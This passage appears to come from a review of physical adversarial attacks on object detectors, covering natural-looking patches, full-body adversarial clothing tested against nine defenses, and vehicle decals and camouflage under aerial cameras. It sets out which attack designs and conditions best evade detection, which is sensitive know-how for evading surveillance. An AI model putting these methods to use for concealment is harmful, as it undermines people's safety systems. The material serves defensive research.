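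NAPGuard's training on sharpened images follows from this idea, and it improved detection. A plain YOLOv5 trained on the same patches scored 68.00 at locating GNAP, 54.48 for DM-NAP and 36.23 for LAP, another natural-looking attack. The new training method alone raised these scores to 88.00, 98.59 and 86.13. But it also raised the score for the conspicuous AdvCloak from 59.94 to 91.22, and for AdvTexture from 69.51 to 93.71. Sharpened copies add variety to the training images, which may help with any difficult patch, not only natural-looking ones.

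Zheng and colleagues reject the frequency explanation. They measured the patches alone and found little difference in high-frequency content between natural and conspicuous ones. Wu and colleagues had measured whole images, which include the patch's border and background, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

As an alternative, Zheng and colleagues propose that defenses fail on natural patches because those patches lie far from the ones the defenses have learned to recognize. They measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes two sets of images through an existing network and compares the resulting features:

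$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here μ is the average feature vector of each set, Σ describes how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature, the formula is the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Two sets with averages of 2 and 5 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 are therefore 9 + 1 = 10 apart. By this measure, the conspicuous patches were close to one another and the natural ones were further away.

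FID alone isn't enough to settle the dispute. The network behind it responds to fine texture as well as content, so a large distance could be partly due to frequency. The benchmark's retraining tests are better evidence. In those tests, SAC gained 7 to 8 points against GNAP and DM-NAP. It gained more against the conspicuous patches in the same training set, where there had been more room for improvement.

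After further training on natural-looking patches, SAC helped about as much against them as it had against a conspicuous one. The evidence comes from an attack paper, *Diffusion to Confusion*, which made 1,000 diffusion patches, pasted them into 10,000 COCO images and continued SAC's training on the result. Against two versions of the attack, the extra training raised AP with SAC from 10.14 to 29.91 and from 11.62 to 29.19. The paper describes this as a slight loss of attack performance and calls its patches still robust. But the new scores are 18 and 21 points above those without a defense, close to the 22 points that the original SAC had gained against the conspicuous AdvPatch.

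NAPGuard's results also fit this explanation. Its training collection, GAP, included nine GNAP patches and three DM-NAP patches. On the benchmark's new patches from the same two methods, its masks overlapped GNAP by only 10.59% and DM-NAP by 35.01%, compared with 65% to 77% for AdvPatch and T-SEA. Twelve patches are a small sample of what a natural patch could show. Wu and colleagues name this variety as one of the two difficulties with natural patches, so their position is closer to this explanation than it first appears.

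Some failures have little to do with naturalness. In the GAP tests, SAC scored 0.00 for locating each of the three natural attacks, and the same on the conspicuous T-SEA and AdvCloak patches. The evidence suggests that networks like SAC fail mainly because the patches differ from those in their training data, though natural patches could still be harder to learn because their fine detail resembles that of ordinary images.

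### Why one defense scored about 90

ASD's results seem to conflict with this picture. Zhang and colleagues tested ASD with an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN against five ready-made patches from the GAN-based attack. AP ranged from 89.62 to 92.67, so natural patches appeared nearly harmless.

Weak patches may explain much of this. Zhang and colleagues give no score for these patches without a defense, or with adversarial training alone. Judging by their labels, four of the five patches were made for detectors other than Faster R-CNN, which usually weakens an attack. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, a GAN-based patch made for a small version of YOLOv4 lowered an undefended Faster R-CNN's score to 59.97, and an unoptimized picture lowered it to 67.01, so the optimization added only about 7 points of damage. If the five patches were similarly weak on Faster R-CNN, ASD had little damage to prevent.

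Zhang and colleagues also did not adapt the natural patches to the defense. ASD with adversarial training reached an AP of 93.21 against a conspicuous AdvPatch made without knowledge of the defense, slightly higher than against any of the five natural patches. Looking natural therefore seems to have helped the attacker a little under the same conditions. AP fell to 88.00 when they adapted AdvPatch to the defense, so a natural patch adapted in the same way might push it below 89.62.

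ASD can also reach a high AP without finding the patches, because an adversarially trained detector can recognize a person with the patch still in view, as it did in the videos of adversarial clothing. SAC can therefore miss a natural patch completely while ASD's detector finds the person wearing it. For the same reason, ASD's scores are of little use in determining whether fine detail or training data explains SAC's failures. A test could separate the two by training one defense on a fixed set of patches, then varying only the fine detail of the patches it faces and reporting undefended scores for each.

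### An invisible patch against six defenses

Limiting visible change gave more dramatic results, though in a setting that favours the attacker. Dutta and Zhang attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, computing a separate patch for each one to make a classifier output "toaster". Each patch covered 14% of its picture. The next table shows the percentage of successful attacks on the ResNet-50 classifier. "Google Patch" is a conspicuous patch from 2017.

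| Defense | Google Patch | IAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| Jedi | 46.8 | 78.6 |
| Digital watermarking | 1.4 | 89.8 |
| DiffPAD | 33.2 | 98.6 |
| Jujutsu | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| DIFFender | 35.5 | 99.8 |
| SAC | 2.7 | 100 |

The invisible and conspicuous patches were equally strong without a defense, so these results don't have the baseline problem of the GNAP results. Dutta and Zhang made the patches before applying any defense and didn't adapt them to the defenses, but all six defenses still mostly failed.

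On ResNet-50, Jujutsu, which searches for salient regions, stopped almost none of the attacks. Low saliency explains only part of this failure, because the heat-map peak lay outside the patch in just 54% of pictures. Jujutsu also checks whether the suspect region, when placed in another picture, gives that picture the same label. A faint change computed for one photograph may not work in another, in which case Jujutsu would not flag it. Jedi, which searches for high entropy, did best, perhaps because the attack favours busy textures, which have high entropy even before they are altered.

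The results don't carry over directly to a camera used to detect people. The attack targeted an image classifier, and changing the label of a whole picture is a different task from hiding a person whom a detector may find in many candidate boxes. The attacker also knew every pixel the patch would replace, but on a real coat those pixels change as the wearer moves and the light shifts.

Dutta and Zhang ran a small test with printed patches, using five kinds of object and five photographs of each from different viewpoints. The attack succeeded 70% of the time on average, but any wrong label counted as a success. The patches also started from a picture of a sticker instead of the surface beneath them, so they weren't invisible in the sense used in the main experiment. The test included no defenses or human viewers.

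On another classifier, a patch covering 2% of the picture succeeded 72.2% of the time, and one covering 14% succeeded 99.4% of the time. The larger patch was also harder to see, because the optimizer could spread the change over more pixels. An attacker with more surface available can therefore make a patch more effective while giving up less of its natural look.

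## Patterns that cover a person's clothing

A pattern printed across a whole shirt and pair of trousers covers several times as much area as a chest patch, and some of it stays visible when the wearer turns around.

### Why area matters

In principle, a larger pattern can do at least as well as a smaller one, because the optimizer could reproduce the small pattern and leave the rest of the cloth plain. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how much the extra surface helps in practice. They put five existing patterns on a simulated 3D figure, first in their original form and then repeated over all the clothing, and ran YOLOv5 without any defense. AdvReal is a newer patch attack.

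| Pattern | ASR, original form | ASR, repeated over all clothing |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 12.6 | 62.1 |
| NatPatch | 37.7 | 66.7 |
| AdvTexture | 39.1 | 96.9 |
| T-SEA | 41.2 | 94.6 |
| AdvReal | 72.5 | 97.2 |

The repeated patterns were copies that had not been re-optimized for the larger surface. Random camouflage over the same clothes had an ASR of only 12.8, so covering someone from neck to ankle in an unfamiliar pattern isn't enough to hide them. However, the test mixed many viewpoints, so part of the gain may come from the pattern being visible from more sides rather than from its size in any single view.

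Wang and colleagues' own pattern also covers all the clothing, but it resembles ordinary camouflage. Their method fills a grid with small tiles from a set of 76, and optimizes both the shapes inside each tile and which tile goes in each cell. The pattern reached an ASR of 97.5 in the same test, versus 73.6 for AdvCaT, the earlier four-colour camouflage. They didn't test any defenses.

Masking a large pattern can also remove too much of the person. ObjectSeeker, the certified defense by Xiang and colleagues, needs at least one mask that removes the whole pattern while keeping most of the object, and ordinary masking defenses need much the same. Suppose a person fills 15,000 pixels of a box 100 pixels wide and 250 high, and clothes make up 80% of those pixels. A perfect mask over a 2,900-pixel patch removes about a fifth of the person, while one over the clothes removes 12,000 pixels and leaves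 only the head, hands and shoes. The detector might then miss the person even though the mask's IoU with the pattern is 100%.

Masking clothes can sometimes work, because a defense may only need to break up the pattern, and a blacked-out body still has a human outline. Zhang and colleagues tested ASD on videos of people wearing non-adaptive AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes. With Jedi, the detector found most people in both kinds of clothes. SAC raised AP from 0.23 to 60.80 for AdvTexture but left it unchanged at 5.94 for AdvCaT.

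### From a larger patch to a whole outfit

In the October 2025 clothing study, Zhang and colleagues began by enlarging an ordinary square patch. Earlier researchers had usually scaled the patch to the person, with an edge c = 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's box. For a box of width w and height h, the patch then covers this share of the box:

$$\frac{c^2(w^2+h^2)}{wh}$$

A box of 100 by 250 pixels has a diagonal of about 269 pixels, so the standard patch is 54 pixels wide and covers about 12% of the box. A patch with edges 1.5 times as long is 81 pixels wide and covers about 26%. It covers a larger share of the person, because the person doesn't fill the box.

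They tested patches between these two sizes on Faster R-CNN, with and without FNC, which caps the strength of the network's internal responses. At the standard size, the undefended detector had an average precision (AP) of 37.30, while FNC kept AP above 53 even when they optimized the patch against it. With FNC, AP stayed above 60 against larger patches made without knowledge of the defense, but it fell quickly as patches optimized against FNC grew. At 1.5 times the standard edge length, the detector with FNC did no better against these optimized patches than the undefended detector did against an ordinary patch of that size.

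Every patch in the experiment was a 300-by-300-pixel image, whatever its size on the person, so the optimizer always had the same number of values to set. But a patch that is only 54 pixels wide in a photograph can't show all that detail, and one 81 pixels wide shows more of it. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of covering more of the body from the effect of showing more usable detail.

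The patch-size test covered only one defense, but the ASD paper has results for several others. All the attacks below were adaptive. AdvPatch is the standard square, AdvTshirt is a larger patch on a shirt, and the last two patterns cover the clothes. The scores are average precision (AP) for Faster R-CNN.

| Defense | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.99 | 8.93 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
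| SAC | 57.72 | 35.53 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Jedi | 64.40 | 27.36 | 2.30 | 0.70 |
| APE | 47.96 | 25.38 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| NAPGuard | 47.00 | 10.86 | 2.17 | 0.43 |

NAPGuard had already lost most of its benefit against the shirt patch. SAC added about 27 points against the shirt patch, more than against the small patch, but almost nothing against full clothing. The switch from photographs to rendered figures in the two clothing columns explains little of the collapse, because an undefended Faster R-CNN scored 86.4 on rendered people in harmless clothes in a closely matching test in *PBCAT*.

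### How the clothing study worked

Zhang and colleagues moved on to clothes because a person holding up a board wider than their body would look odd. They placed a 3D figure in front of 376 background pictures and optimized the colour of every pixel on its shirt and trousers, keeping another 130 backgrounds for testing. They didn't try to make the result look natural.

On a real body, the pattern never sits exactly where it did in the simulation. They therefore made the texture 10% larger than necessary in each direction and used a randomly placed crop of it at every step, so that no part of the pattern could depend on an exact position. To make the real clothes, they printed the central crop on fabric and had it tailored.

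The nine defenses were FNC, LGS, IDBD, SAC, APE, Jedi, NAPGuard, the Universal Defensive Frame (UDF) and adversarial training against faint noise. The last two don't try to locate the pattern. UDF surrounds each picture with a trained border.

Seven of the nine defenses failed in simulation, with AP no higher than 5.32, against a texture that Zhang and colleagues had optimized only against undefended Faster R-CNN. AP was 62.65 with adversarial training and 7.59 with FNC, so they made a separate texture against each of those two defenses, which lowered AP to 5.97 and 0.91 respectively. Results were similar for FCOS, a detector of a different design, where no defense kept AP above 6.74.

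A texture made for one defense often worked less well against another. For example, the texture made for the adversarially trained detector left FNC with an AP of 22.30. Zhang and colleagues therefore optimized one more texture jointly against three versions of Faster R-CNN: one undefended, one with FNC and one adversarially trained. They did not use the other seven defenses to design it.

### One outfit against nine defenses

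Two people, 178 to 188 cm tall, wore the printed clothes and turned in a circle 4 metres from a camera. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 64 frames of each person per outfit. The table compares the outfit made against the undefended detector ("simple") with the one made jointly against three versions of the detector ("joint"). The random textures are a harmless control.

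| Defense | Random texture, simulated: AP | Joint, simulated: AP | Simple, printed: ASR | Joint, printed: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.52 | 0.19 | 96.09 | 96.09 |
| FNC | 89.05 | 3.71 | 95.31 | 98.44 |
| SAC | 48.46 | 0.60 | 96.09 | 96.09 |
| NAPGuard | 87.35 | 0.60 | 96.09 | 96.09 |
| APE | 88.31 | 0.36 | 92.19 | 94.53 |
| Jedi | 88.65 | 17.24 | 78.91 | 87.50 |
| LGS | 89.21 | 1.19 | 28.12 | 82.81 |
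| UDF | 73.25 | 1.65 | 72.66 | 81.25 |
| IDBD | 88.31 | 0.76 | 25.00 | 69.53 |
| Adversarial training | 93.72 | 11.08 | 5.47 | 64.84 |

The joint outfit, designed against several defenses at once, hid its wearers in 96.09% of frames without a defense, in 64.84% with adversarial training and in 69.53% to 98.44% with the other eight defenses. Designing for several defenses made the attack only a little less effective. An outfit designed only against adversarial training hid people in 76.56% of frames with that defense, about 12 points more than the joint outfit, but in only 67.97% without a defense.

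SAC and NAPGuard scored exactly the same as no defense. The same was true for the two other printed outfits, made against FNC and against adversarial training. Most likely, their masks changed nothing and the detector saw the original frames. Zhang and colleagues don't report the masks, so this is inferred from the matching scores. SAC did better on AdvTexture clothes, so it can react to printed clothing, perhaps when the pattern repeats a unit that resembles the squares in its training set.

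SAC also did badly on the random textures, where AP fell from 88.52 to 48.46. It probably masked the harmless patterns and much of the people wearing them. SAC left scores on ordinary photographs unchanged, so testing on those doesn't reveal this weakness. An operator who expects brightly patterned clothes should include them in the clean test images. No one was filmed in a harmless printed outfit, so the footage doesn't show how often any of the defenses would make the detector miss such a person on a real camera.

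Jedi scored highest against the joint texture in simulation but ranked only fifth in print. Zhang and colleagues attribute its better simulated result to unrealistic rendering. LGS and IDBD did better in print. Both had a simulated AP below 2 against the simple texture, but the printed version succeeded in only 28.12% and 25.00% of frames, respectively. These results show that printing can change which defense looks best. *PBCAT* argues that digital tests are sufficient because printing weakens attacks, which may hold for attack strength but doesn't address changes in how defenses rank.

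### Viewing angle and distance

At 4 metres, the joint outfit succeeded more than 80% of the time from the front, whichever defense was used. Most defenses did best when the wearer stood side-on, probably because the camera saw less of the pattern. But side views don't always favour the defender. In the *AdvTiles* simulations, YOLOv5 missed people in harmless random camouflage in 49.3% of pictures from the side and 24.0% from the front.

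Zhang and colleagues also filmed the wearers walking towards and away from the camera. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 99.22% of the time on average. The attack became much less effective against LGS and UDF beyond about 6 metres, while IDBD and Jedi worked better as defenses at short range.

When Zhang and colleagues averaged over all viewing angles, the ASR fell with distance for every defense except Jedi and adversarial training. IDBD's trend therefore depends on which views the average includes. They suggest that the adversarially trained detector does worse at longer distances because it is poor at finding small objects. The ASR stayed above 20% for every defense at every distance they tested.

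### How far the clothing results reach

The study covers only person detection, with two types of detector, and the tests with printed patterns used only Faster R-CNN. Frames of two people turning on the spot resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated photographs. FNC's ASR of 98.44 is only about three frames worse than no defense, too small a difference to show that FNC made things worse.

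NutNet and PAD, two of the three best defenses in the APDE benchmark, were not among the nine. Neither has been tested against this outfit, although the problem of masking the wearer applies to both.

The study may understate the danger in another respect, because the joint outfit was adaptive only against FNC and adversarial training. Clothes designed specifically against LGS or IDBD could do more damage. A thermal camera wouldn't necessarily help either. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) combined printed colours with squares of aluminium film and hid people from detectors that use both visible and thermal images. The average ASR was 71.0 with real clothes.

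### Training the detector instead of finding the pattern

If masking the clothes also hides the person, a defender can instead train the detector to recognize people wearing the pattern. Adversarial training against faint noise gives some protection. Training on patches alone gives almost none against patterned clothing, so *PBCAT* combines patches with faint noise during training.

For each object in a training picture, PBCAT has a 50% chance of adding a patch. It chooses the patch's position at random, near the middle of the object's box, because a fixed position would tell the detector where the box is. It divides the patch into 64 small squares and keeps the 32 where changes to the pixels would affect the detector's error most. These squares together have the same area as the standard patch in the clothing study. PBCAT then adds faint noise to the whole picture and trains the detector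 on the result:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_p,\,\delta_g}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_p\odot M+\delta_g),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here M selects the 32 squares, δ<sub>p</sub> can change their pixels by up to 64/255, about a quarter of the brightness range, and δ<sub>g</sub> can change any pixel by up to 4/255. This faint noise can reach every part of an object while leaving it recognizable. To save time, PBCAT uses the same gradient computation to update both the attack and the detector's weights. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training with faint noise alone.

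The next table gives AP for people under adaptive attacks.

| Faster R-CNN | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| FNC | 96.8 | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Trained on faint noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Trained on patches alone | – | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

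Ten defenses that don't use this kind of training, including SAC, PatchZero and NAPGuard, scored 6.0 or less against both kinds of clothing. PBCAT roughly doubled the score of faint-noise training against AdvTexture, even though neither kind of clothing appeared in its training images. PBCAT needs no masking step, and its scores are close to those of ASD with an adversarially trained detector in a similar test (70.08 and 54.64).

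Training with larger patches didn't improve detection of people in full adversarial clothing. In a version of PBCAT with 16 squares per patch, doubling the patch's edge length lowered AP against AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6. The researchers suspect that a strong pattern over the whole object destroys the information the detector should learn from. Masking has a similar problem, since it also leaves too little of the person visible.

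Small design choices also had large effects. AP against AdvTexture was only 14.2 when PBCAT kept 32 squares at random, and 19.0 when it kept the top 70% of squares instead of the top half. The researchers compared these settings on the same attacks used in the main results, so the chosen settings may suit those attacks better than others.

AdvTexture and AdvCaT are also easier to defend against than the clothing study's textures, because AdvTexture has to repeat across the cloth and AdvCaT has to look like camouflage, while Zhang and colleagues could set every pixel freely. Both papers tested a Faster R-CNN that the same earlier work had trained on faint noise. It scored 30.5 and 39.6 against the restricted patterns but 5.97 against an unrestricted one. PBCAT's AP of 60.2 could therefore be much lower against unrestricted clothing patterns, which the PBCAT paper doesn't test.

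PBCAT's results on other detectors were uneven. On FCOS, it scored 55.1 against AdvTexture and 26.0 against AdvCaT, while on DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, it scored 16.8 against AdvTexture and 56.8 against AdvCaT. The researchers didn't train a YOLO detector because the method starts from an adversarially trained network, and none was available for YOLO's designs.

The physical evidence for PBCAT is four videos from the designers of AdvTexture and AdvCaT. The detector trained with PBCAT found the wearers in most frames, but the paper gives no numbers. Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-authored the clothing study and the papers on AdvTexture, AdvCaT, ASD and PBCAT, so much of the evidence on defending against adversarial clothes comes from one research group and its collaborators.

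## Experiments on painted and wrapped vehicles

Steel panels don't fold like cloth, so an attacker can predict fairly well how a pattern will look on a vehicle. Distance is a bigger problem, because the camera may be on a street, rooftop, drone or satellite, and a pattern that is sharp from one may blur into a single colour from another.

### Simulated paint and flat prints

CAMOU (2019), an early method for computing vehicle camouflage, and later methods such as RAUCA (2024) start from a 3D model of a vehicle in a simulator. Software covers the model with a texture, renders images of it and changes the texture to lower a detector's score. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, point out that this requires exact geometry, camera settings and lighting, which are usually available only in simulation. Paint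 designed this way may therefore not work on a real vehicle. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes a 2022 method that worked on a 3D-printed vehicle, but the result looked suspicious.

Other researchers cover part of the vehicle with flat prints, which are easier to make and remove. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, by Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, cites a 2020 experiment in which patches meant to hide vehicles from an aerial detector became less effective as distance increased.

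### Paper patches on real cars

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, June 2026) compares patches on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around it. The digital tests are new, but the physical results repeat those in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). All the physical scores match published ones, as do the numbers of video frames. The caption of the 2026 table cites the earlier paper, but the text presents the filming as part of the new study.

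For the original experiment, Du and colleagues printed the patches on coated paper and used three of their own cars, one grey, one white and one blue. The roof patch measured 1.19 by 0.84 metres, and each of the three ground strips measured 3.2 by 0.2 metres. They filmed from a tenth floor, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector was YOLOv3, which they had retrained on overhead photographs of cars.

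They measured how much the patches lowered the detector's objectness score for each car. The table also includes their digital tests, in which they pasted patches into photographs of the same places.

| Camera | Patch | Random pattern, pasted | Optimized, pasted | Optimized, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 40 m | Roof | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Building, 40 m | Ground strips | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
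| Drone, 60 m | Roof | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

At 40 metres, the roof patch was about as effective in print as in the digital test, but the ground strips lost much of their effect. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placement and changes in viewpoint disturb the strips' position relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with the car. At 60 metres, the patch lowered the blue car's score by 79% but the white car's by only 25%.

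Nobody filmed the cars with a harmless printed sheet on the roof, so these figures don't show how much of the reduction came from the optimized pattern. The digital controls suggest that covering the roof could account for much of it. In the drone images, a pasted random pattern lowered the score by 51%, more than the real patch did on the white or the grey car. A car can also still be detected after its score drops. If the score starts at 0.95, a 25% reduction leaves it at 0.71, above a detection threshold of 0.5.

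The new digital tests have the same problem. Without patches, the detector's mean average precision on the street images was 56.22. The last column below gives the damage caused by a random pattern as a share of the damage caused by the optimized pattern in the same position.

| Position | Random pattern | Optimized pattern | Share also caused by random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20.01 | 5.98 | 72% |
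| Three strips around the car | 27.28 | 7.46 | 59% |
| Two strips beside the car | 39.65 | 10.85 | 37% |

The optimized patterns caused most of the loss for the two side strips, but a random pattern caused most of it in the other two positions. Woo and Lee nevertheless attribute the loss mainly to the optimized patterns. They also rank the three strips as the strongest digital attack because the strips lowered objectness the most, by 86% compared with 73% for the roof patch. However, the roof patch lowered average precision slightly more.

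Neither paper tested a defense. Woo and Lee recommend looking for abnormal patterns on vehicle surfaces and checking whether detections stay consistent from one video frame to the next.

### Decals under an overhead camera

The September 2026 decal study used a simulated city, where the researchers could set the camera's position exactly. They optimized a decal 2 metres square on seven vehicles and tested it on three others, a box truck and two pickups. The camera was 19 to 63 metres up, at angles from straight down to 70 degrees off vertical. They restricted the decal to colours measured from a real printer.

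The study counts an attack as successful if a detector finds a vehicle without the decal but misses it with the decal on. The control is an ordinary, unoptimized cargo design of the same size. The four object detectors missed between 2.9% and 6.8% of vehicles with an optimized decal, and between 1.1% and 4.9% with the control. Optimizing the pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the miss rate, which is close to no effect.

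The decal worked better on some segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. DeepLabv3 missed 77% of vehicles with the optimized decal and 17% with the control. SegFormer-B0, one of the two networks the researchers optimized the decal against, missed 12.7% and 0.1%, respectively.

For SegFormer-B0, success depended strongly on the camera's position. The table covers only views from almost directly above.

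| Altitude | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 3.6% |

The decal also became less effective as the camera moved away from vertical. Over all altitudes, it succeeded on 28.9% of vehicles when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical, 4.0% at 40 to 50 degrees, and none beyond 60 degrees. The decline is steep, but the exact percentages are uncertain because the results for each altitude come from only 55 to 68 images of the same three vehicles.

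For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues photographed two die-cast models, each with and without a printed decal. They scaled the camera distance so that a model looked as large as a real vehicle would from the air. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 fell within the simulated range of altitudes, and the decals failed in all 21. They succeeded in only one pair, which was taken at a closer range.

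They calculate from the 21 failures that the true success rate is probably below 13.3%. The comparable rate in simulation was 12.1%, so the test can't show whether printing weakened the attack. The calculation treats the 21 pairs as independent, although they came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one trial, the upper limit rises to about 35%.

Shrestha and colleagues didn't test a defense. They hypothesize that the decal's lack of fine detail could make it harder to find with methods that rely on pixel gradients, such as LGS.

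### Repainting vehicles in photographs

Fang and colleagues, funded by the US Army's research laboratory, used a diffusion model to repaint entire vehicles in existing photographs, keeping each vehicle's shape while lowering a detector's confidence. In one version, the vehicle looks like its immediate surroundings, and in the other it looks like something typical of the scene, such as grass beside a highway or trees near a parking lot.

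The method was tested on 728 aerial images of cars in New Zealand, at 12.5 cm per pixel. Average precision for Faster R-CNN fell from 98.3 to 18.3 when the cars were edited to match their surroundings and to 27.5 when they were edited to match the scene. For ViTDet, a transformer-based detector, it fell from 97.8 to 13.7 and 11.1 respectively. Scores also fell below 20 on 400 ordinary photographs of vehicles, including boats and aeroplanes. The edits transferred fairly well between detectors. YOLOv8 scored 19.3 on aerial images edited to fool Faster R-CNN, compared with 95.4 on the originals.

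Some of the effect came from the cars simply blending in. When Fang and colleagues repainted the aerial images without trying to fool ViTDet, its score still fell to 85.2 for cars that matched their surroundings and 52.9 for cars that matched the scene. Ordinary camouflage is a different problem for a defender than an adversarial patch, because it has no unusual pattern to find.

These scores probably overstate what real paint could do, since the model produces a new paint scheme for every image. In the decal study, a single printable decal fooled SegFormer-B0 in 41.7% of 24 images taken from almost directly above, while a separate printable decal for each image fooled it every time. Real paint has to work on the same vehicle from every side and in changing light. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model the vehicle's three-dimensional shape, its materials or changes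 of viewpoint.

Another doubt concerns resolution. The aerial images were 112 pixels wide, and the researchers enlarged them to 512 pixels before editing, so each pixel then represented about 2.7 cm on the ground. Unless the software shrinks the edited images before detection, the new paint can contain details too fine for the original camera to have recorded.

In a physical test, the researchers projected the edited images onto 3D-printed models and photographed the models with a phone. Detection confidence dropped clearly. The projected image had been made for that camera position, so the test doesn't show whether the camouflage would work from other angles.

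Fang and colleagues also ran two defenses on their ordinary photographs. One removes noise from the whole image, and the other smooths it while preserving edges. Neither tries to locate a pattern. Noise removal raised Faster R-CNN's score from 15.0 to 29.8 for vehicles that matched their surroundings, compared with 85.6 on the original photographs. Across both detectors and both styles, noise removal recovered 17% to 24% of the lost precision, and smoothing recovered 9% to 13%. The researchers conclude that changes to a vehicle's overall appearance are hard to filter out because they don't depend on fine noise. This explanation is reasonable, but a defense that locates the pattern might have done better or worse than these filters.

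In the survey of human viewers, participants chose which of three methods best matched the reference area. They preferred the new method 53.1% of the time for immediate surroundings and 85.3% for scene elements. They were not asked to search for vehicles, so the survey doesn't show whether the camouflage would hide a vehicle from a person.

### Camouflage palettes and street-level patches

The patterns in the Voronoi study, by researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB, look more like ordinary military camouflage. A Voronoi pattern divides a surface into angular cells, each containing the points nearest to one seed. The optimization moves the seeds but can't change the colours, which come from fixed palettes such as woodland, desert and urban.

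These patterns were tested only digitally and only on people. On rendered figures with patterned clothes, YOLOv10's average precision was 59 to 70 with random Voronoi patterns and 26 to 29 with optimized ones. Pasting the pattern as a patch onto people in ordinary photographs lowered the score only from 45 to between 39 and 42. This agrees with the clothing results, in which patterns became much more effective once they covered the whole outfit.

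The random patterns had the same colours and cell structure, so they serve as a control and show that most of the effect in the rendered tests came from how the cells were arranged. The effect also depended on the exact colours. Replacing the whole palette removed nearly all of it, and changing a single colour reduced it by up to 17 points. Dust, fading and evening light change every colour on a vehicle at once, so paint might lose much of its effect outdoors. The study tested no defenses and left physical tests to future work.

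In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their patch, AdvAD, on vehicles at street level. They placed it on the backs and sides of trucks in a driving simulator, then printed it and attached it to real vehicles. They claim high success rates in the physical tests but report no rates for the simulated trucks or the real vehicles, only example pictures.

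The paper's only scores come from patches pasted into standard photo collections. On COCO, the mean average precision of three detectors was 28.3 with AdvAD and 54.2 with a plain grey patch. The results table lists NAPGuard as a competing attack, so the paper contains no evidence about how well NAPGuard would detect AdvAD.

### How many pixels a decal gets

Suppose a camera looks straight down at a truck 7 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, with a square decal 1 metre across on its roof. The decal covers about 6% of the truck at any distance, but far fewer pixels show its pattern when the camera is farther away.

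| Ground covered by one pixel | Truck length | Decal width | Pixels on the decal | Narrowest visible stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 233 pixels | 33 pixels | about 1,100 | 3 cm |
| 10 cm | 70 pixels | 10 pixels | 100 | 10 cm |
| 30 cm | 23 pixels | 3 pixels | about 11 | 30 cm |

A camera averages everything that falls within one pixel. At 10 cm per pixel, black and white stripes 2 cm wide become uniform grey, however well they were optimized. At this resolution, the decal can show at most five pairs of light and dark stripes. At 30 cm per pixel, it can show fewer than two pairs, and the whole pattern covers about 11 pixels, compared with nearly 3,000 for the standard patch in the clothing example.

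The decal study's results fit this explanation. Based on the camera's focal length, the 2-metre decal was about 47 to 75 pixels wide at altitudes of 19 to 30 metres, where it succeeded 69.1% of the time. At 50 to 63 metres, it was 23 to 28 pixels wide and succeeded 3.6% of the time. The decal covered the same share of the vehicle at both altitude ranges, so the loss of detail is the most likely cause of the drop in success.

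Lower resolution also makes the defender's task harder. With three levels, the wavelet method ASD measures contrast in cells 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide. At 10 cm per pixel, the decal is little wider than one 8-pixel cell. ASD averages neighbouring cells, so its coarsest measurement covers an area 24 pixels (2.4 metres) wide. The decal fills only about a sixth of that area, and the plain roof around it lowers the score. The 2-pixel cells still work because a block of several fits inside the decal.

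At 30 cm per pixel, even the finest measurement is too coarse for the decal. Three 2-pixel cells side by side cover 1.8 metres, and the decal fills less than a third of the area that ASD averages. A decal with very strong contrast could still exceed the threshold, but so could a windscreen, a roof hatch or a small shadow.

Masking also becomes riskier. At 30 cm per pixel, the truck is about 8 pixels wide, so a single cell at ASD's coarsest level covers its full width. A mask that would remove a small piece of a person's shirt in a street photograph could remove a third of the truck. ASD also runs the detector on the unmasked image, which would limit the harm. Enlarging the image first wouldn't restore detail, and it would lower the contrast between neighbouring pixels by spreading each change in brightness over more of them.

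An attacker can compensate for low resolution by covering more of the vehicle with larger shapes. Paint over the truck's whole upper surface would cover about 1,750 pixels at 10 cm per pixel and 190 at 30 cm. A pattern of that size is easier for a defense to measure, but masking it removes most of the truck.

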